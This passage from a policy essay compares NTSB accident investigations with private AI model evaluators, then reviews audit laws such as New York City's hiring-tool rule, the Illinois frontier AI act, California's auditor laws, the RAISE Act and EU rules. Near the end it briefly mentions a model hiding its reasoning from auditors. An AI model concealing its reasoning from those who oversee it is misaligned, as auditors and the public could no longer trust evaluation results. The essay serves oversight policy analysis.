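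At the airport, the FAA and the Army have since agreed to close a helicopter route and to suspend "visual separation", in which people keep aircraft apart by watching them, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026). But in July 2026 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the serious gaps that had contributed to the crash.

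Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports that by September the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations unacceptable. The FAA may not have carried out the other 22 recommendations, because the ratings concern replies, and a reply may contain only a plan and a timetable. As with the Oversight Board's 74%, it matters whether the figure counts promises or finished work.

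One of the rejected replies concerned ADS-B In, a system that lets pilots see other aircraft on a cockpit display. Aircraft in crowded airspace must already broadcast their position through its counterpart, ADS-B Out, but they need not carry equipment to receive the broadcasts. The NTSB found in simulations that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. The helicopter's ADS-B Out was switched off, so the warning would presumably have depended on ground stations relaying the helicopter's position from radar.

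### Waiting for a disaster

The Board had long urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*. The FAA used to call the system unnecessary but now says it supports ADS-B In "and technologies like it". In July 2026 its head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the FAA could move forward without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Board had no power to make the FAA act earlier, even though the law didn't prevent the FAA from doing so.

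After the collision, lawmakers competed to show that they agreed with the Board, although it had no vote in Congress. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the Board had finished its report. In the House, the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. House leaders preferred their own bill, the ALERT Act. The Board objected that the original version did not fully adopt several of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The House passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, and by then its sponsors were saying that it answered all 50 of the Board's recommendations and incorporated its feedback, as FOX 5 DC's *House approves ALERT Act following deadly midair collision over DC* (2026) reports.

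On 17 November senators announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they had not settled the rules for military aircraft, although one of the two aircraft that collided was a military helicopter. The victims' families had organised the event where the senators spoke, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. It is hard to say how much the Board's arguments and the families each contributed to the progress, but the families could point to a specific remedy because the Board had already worked one out.

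Positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast, also took decades to adopt. The Board first recommended such automatic control after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, and it repeated the advice after later accidents. Congress required the system on many lines in 2008, weeks after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The railways finished installing it in 2020.

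The Board eventually got its way on the railways, but it took almost forty years, and people died in the meantime in accidents that the system could have prevented. An adviser can rely on persuading people eventually only if the harm from each rejection is survivable, which may not be true of some of the dangers that AI evaluators study.

### Dismissing a Board member

The NTSB originally belonged to the Department of Transportation, whose decisions it often had to criticise. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made it a separate agency because, according to SlashGear's *What Does NTSB Stand For*, Congress reasoned that investigators might find fault with the department's rules. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party. The Act allows the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency,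 neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

On 5 May 2025 the White House emailed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the Board's vice chair, to say his position was terminated immediately. The email gave no reason, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026) reports that experts could not remember a similar firing at the NTSB. The White House later said the reason was performance.

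In March 2026 the White House also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been a public face of the Reagan investigation. It cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings. Inman denied them all and called his removal "a political hit job", according to FlightGlobal. He had recently questioned whether ADS-B In was ready, but nobody has shown a connection to his dismissal.

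Brown sued, arguing that Donald Trump had removed him without lawful cause and because he was Black. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on 31 October 2026, relying on *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision from that June about members of the Federal Trade Commission. The conservative outlet RedState describes her reasoning in detail in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She acknowledged that Trump had violated the 1974 restriction, but held that Congress could not impose it because NTSB members exercise executive power, for example by investigating accidents and issuing binding regulations. She also found that Brown had not adequately alleged discrimination. The court's docket showed no appeal by mid-November.

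Under the ruling, the Board's legal authority to investigate, the power a private evaluator most obviously lacks, is part of the reason the president can now dismiss its members at will.

The dismissals do not seem to have made the Board more lenient so far. It blamed the FAA for the collision after Brown was dismissed, and it rejected a third of the FAA's replies in its September 2026 ratings, after Inman was dismissed. The collision finding is weaker evidence, because the accident happened nine days after Trump took office and the decisions behind it were mostly made under earlier administrations. The ratings are a better test because they criticised the FAA under its current leadership. An accident that investigators traced to a decision by the White House itself would be a harder test.

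The president can also change the Board through his appointments. Brown's seat went to John DeLeeuw, a former managing director of safety and efficiency at American Airlines (Reuters, *Todd Inman*, 2026). He took office in March 2026, too late to vote on the report about the Reagan collision. His experience is useful, but outsiders may reasonably wonder about his independence in future investigations that involve his former employer, as they do about evaluators who used to work for AI developers. More appointments will follow. In August, Vice Chairman Graham announced his retirement, which would leave three members in office unless a new one joined before 2 October (Ryan, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, 2026).

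### What a private AI evaluator lacks

METR, Apollo and Transluce need an invitation, whereas the NTSB investigates because an accident has happened. The company involved cannot refuse, choose a friendlier investigator or threaten to exclude the NTSB next time, so the Board has no quasi-rent to protect with airlines and manufacturers. It can demand records that nobody has offered, and it writes its conclusions without the company's approval. When it makes a recommendation to the government, a named official has to answer, and a regulator with power over the whole industry, such as the FAA, can carry it out. American evaluators of frontier models have no equivalent regulator to receive their recommendations.

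The NTSB also has an easier case to make than AI evaluators do. After a crash, nobody disputes that the danger was real, and investigators can usually point to wreckage and recordings. AI evaluators often have to warn about a catastrophe that has never occurred, based on tests that the developer can call unrealistic.

A contract could supply some of what is missing. A developer could promise to answer each recommendation within 90 days, with a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing, and let the evaluator publish the answer. The developer could also accept the Board's division of labour, so that its own engineers would supply facts and check them for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. Any objections to the conclusions would go into a public file. After the Hugging Face attack, METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of its report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Under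 such a rule, readers could have seen what OpenAI asked for.

A contract between an evaluator and a developer cannot create subpoena power or a regulator. But the president cannot dismiss the directors of a private evaluator such as METR, a protection that the NTSB has lost.

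## Laws that require outside audits

A legislature can take away a company's right to refuse an audit, which no contract can do. New York City tried this with hiring software before any American state tried it with frontier AI, and its experience shows that requiring an audit achieves little by itself.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs in the city must commission an independent bias audit, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes the law as the first to require independent bias testing of commercial machine learning software.

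The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and draws extra attention from regulators. Under Local Law 144, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 had to publish it but could keep using the tool unchanged.

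Groves and her colleagues found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The number of employers that broke the law is unknown, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. An employer that decides its recruiters still make the real decisions can conclude that it needs no audit.

The city first planned to make software vendors commission the audits. After lobbying by vendors and large employers, it put the duty on employers instead. Employers therefore might not hold the data the auditor needed. Auditors commonly name access to data as their greatest obstacle, and Groves recommends that future laws specify what companies must hand over.

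Enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible for the law checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to a review the comptroller published in December 2025.

The law did give auditors a standard test, and some told the researchers that it had led companies to adopt better practices more widely. But it didn't require employers to respond to the audit's findings. An auditor who found a biased tool could only hope that the employer would be embarrassed, or that a rejected applicant would read the figures and sue under other laws.

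### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also required yearly outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement from both in 2025, according to the policy memo *AI Audits*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state's frontier AI law requires them.

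Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit their compliance with the Act's main safety section. These developers are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. METR has never had such a right. In return, the developer may impose security rules, including limiting notes and requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. Those rules are understandable as protection for trade secrets, but they could make it hard to compare a document with one read weeks earlier.

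The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The ban on financial interests would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still holds Goodfire shares. It is less clear whether the ban would stop Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, because the Act does not define a financial interest.

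The Act does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the next year. An auditor therefore still has DeAngelo's quasi-rent to lose, and the yearly legal requirement may increase it by guaranteeing that some auditor will earn the fee. The Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it. Illinois could have collected audit fees in the same way and appointed the auditors itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

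### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer decides what to promise on each subject, and the auditor mostly checks whether the developer has kept those promises.

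If a developer promises that outside biologists will spend 200 hours testing every new model before release, but manages only 150, its auditor has to report a deviation. Another developer that promises to arrange "appropriate expert input" can pass by telephoning one biologist. The first developer is more careful but gets the worse report, and its lawyers will probably suggest a vaguer promise for next year.

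Josephine Schwab makes the same objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. She thinks auditors should also repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. The Illinois audit requires none of this, although the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements when it finds a deviation. A developer could pass every audit without letting the auditor test a model. The kind of work METR does therefore remains voluntary in Illinois, and the developer need only disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

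The auditor may also struggle to get information from employees. The Act protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor. This omission matters more after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

### Who sees the Illinois report, and who can act

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that threatens security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can.

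The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the Act again gives it to them "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general might get one during a lawsuit, for example. But the Act gives officials no clear right to the full report, although an earlier Illinois bill did, according to *AI Audits*. This omission is a serious weakness because the people best placed to act on a finding may not be able to read the evidence for it.

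A developer violates the Illinois Act if it breaks its own framework, skips the audit, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable audit could therefore be used as evidence for a penalty, unlike an unfavourable ratio under Local Law 144.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, and it would have little effect on the largest developers. The Act also gives neither the auditor nor the attorney general an express power to hold back a model after an unfavorable audit.

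### California's registers and New York's description

California took a different course. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

The first law, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these auditors charge market rates if the fee does not depend on the result. The assessed company must not control them. Each year they report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, but not on their findings about any company.

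The bill's more ambitious July version would have set up a commission to publish standards for AI systems, including "advanced" standards well above the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The final law provides for working groups instead of a commission, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

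The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains some of the rules that Joe Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. People taking part in an audit also may not negotiate for a job with the audited company. One evaluator negotiated for a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's November study of the company.

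An earlier draft would have barred auditors, for a year after the audit, from taking a job with the company they audited. Legislators dropped that restriction, so an auditor can now discuss a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must also describe any gaps in its access, a disclosure that evaluators have worked hard to get from developers. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report only to the audited company, which already knows what access it refused.

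New York's RAISE Act requires less. Schwab explains that large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of their safeguards. A developer can meet this requirement even if the third party's assessment is superficial. However, the Act treats a developer's breach of its own framework as a violation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois both expressly bar private lawsuits over such violations, which leaves enforcement to the state.

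### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, but does not itself require outside audits. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on these requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

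Under the Code, a developer should include the results of independent external evaluations in each model report it sends to the European AI Office, or explain why there are none. The evaluators should be qualified, have adequate access and resources, and work without interference. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offers unattractive terms.

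Following the Code helps a developer show that it is complying with the AI Act, but is not conclusive proof. A developer can comply by other means, but must then persuade the AI Office that they are adequate. External evaluation therefore has a firmer basis under the Code than under the White House Accord, whose signatories face no penalty for ignoring it.

The table compares the provisions.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
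|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit required | Yearly from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No | Signatories commit to external evaluation, with exceptions |
| Selection and payment | Developer selects and may pay | Assessed company may pay market rates | Client may pay reasonable fees | Left to developer | Developer selects |
| Independence rules | No financial interest either way; fee independent of result | No control by assessed company; fee independent of result | No interests that impair judgement; limits on recent and future jobs; accountants follow their own rules | None | Evaluators must be independent and qualified |
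| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules | No right to access | No right to access; auditor must report gaps | No right to access | Adequate access and resources |
| Recipient of report | Developer; redacted copy to state officials | Not specified | Audited company | No audit report required | AI Office, within the model report |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Criteria for recognising auditors | Auditors' registration details | Developer's description of how it uses third parties | Summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
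| Penalties | Attorney general can seek penalties from developer | State can withdraw an auditor's recognition | State can remove an auditor from the register | State can penalise developer for breaking its framework | Commission can fine developer for breaking the AI Act, but not the Code alone |
| Sources | Illinois General Assembly | GovBuddy | CalMatters | Schwab, Wilson Sonsini | *AI Audits* |

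### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois Act. The closest working example is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must pay for an independent audit that covers their duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to elections.

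Each platform chooses its own auditor, but the auditor may not have sold it other services connected with the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after. The same firm may audit a platform for no more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures.

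Platforms publish the audit and their response to it. They may remove confidential information from the public versions, but must send the complete ones to the European Commission and a national regulator. Illinois could have copied this arrangement, which protects trade secrets from competitors without hiding evidence from officials. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its global annual turnover for breaking the law, a much larger threat than $1 million.

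The European Commission also investigates platforms itself under the Digital Services Act. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, followed an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before platforms had published their first audits. A regulator with its own investigators can check whether an auditor missed something, which the Illinois attorney general will find difficult with a redacted report.

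Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the Act in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* before those first audits appeared. They worried that large traditional audit firms would standardise the work, and that tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors would dilute more ambitious methods. They also observed that once a law names who may audit, the law determines whose judgement counts, rather than researchers and politicians. In Suchman's terms, a statute can give an accounting firm cognitive legitimacy as an auditor of algorithms before the firm has shown that it can do the job.

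### What the developers propose for Washington

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals in June 2026 that differ on what should happen after a bad result.

OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement, to evaluate them before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that how well the requirement worked would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. AISI's unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra show how easily an evaluator could miss a deadline.

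Anthropic asked for more. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the company's proposal, developers would also have to engage an independent evaluator, which would publish its own review of their risk reports and say whether the redactions were justified. The evaluator could generally publish what it liked, except confidential information. Anthropic nevertheless required SecureBio to get its approval before publishing a review that autumn. A company can fairly wait to follow a rule until it binds competitors too, but following this one sooner would have put little burden on Anthropic.

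OpenAI's plan would also override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could do this quickly, while a national system's test methods and certified assessors would take years to develop. Illinois audits might then end before anything replaced them. The Illinois Act has a less drastic way to avoid duplication. It lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if the state finds the rule equivalent and the rule requires audits at least as strict.

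### Paperwork, accountants and lawsuits

The best argument for a mandate is that developers can't avoid scrutiny by declining an audit. Suppose ten developers have published frameworks and three are breaking theirs. If audits are voluntary, those three decline, and perhaps four others decline to save money or protect secrets. The public sees seven developers without an audit and can't tell which of them are breaking their frameworks. If all ten must have an audit and the auditors catch two of the three violators, the public learns about those two, but the third is still among the eight developers with clean reports.

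Audits provide this benefit only if they can find problems. If all ten developers write frameworks as vague as "appropriate expert input", all ten will get clean reports, and the public may be worse informed than before because it will take those reports as evidence of safety. The worry about routine paperwork is therefore justified for a law like Illinois's, which requires the audit but lets the developer write most of the criteria. This is a reason to set minimum standards for frameworks rather than to abandon audits. Self-assessment can also be routine paperwork. Schwab recalls that American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

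The worry about large accounting firms has some basis in California's law. If a licensed accounting firm follows its profession's general standards, AB 1405 treats it as meeting the independence rules that other auditors must satisfy one by one. The state accountancy board, not the agency that runs the register, then investigates complaints against it. The profession's standards also require independence, so accounting firms aren't free to have conflicts of interest. But a large firm can use its existing compliance department, while a small non-profit has to learn a new set of rules.

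Large accounting firms would depend less on any one developer than METR or Apollo does, but they are weaker at finding problems because few accountants know how a model might hide its reasoning. *AI Audits* therefore recommends teams that mix accountants with safety specialists. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, which a firm could satisfy by hiring some. A mixed team could work well if the specialists can publish a dissent when the accountants soften their findings. Otherwise, the firm could edit the specialists' findings, just as a developer client can.

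Developers could also use audits to defend themselves in court. An early version of SB 813 included a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, a company's audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

That is a sensible compromise, but the wording is odd because it makes the performance of an audit relevant without mentioning the result. A developer's lawyers will emphasise that it hired a recognised auditor, and the injured person's lawyers will have to obtain the report and show what it found. OpenAI has already pointed to independent reports in answering California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, so developers don't need a statute to encourage them to make this argument.

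Because SB 813 leaves audits voluntary, a developer that fears a bad report can avoid creating evidence against itself by not commissioning one. A mandate would remove that choice. It would also weaken an audit's value as a defence, because a company could hardly present the audit as proof of unusual care if the law required every competitor to have one.
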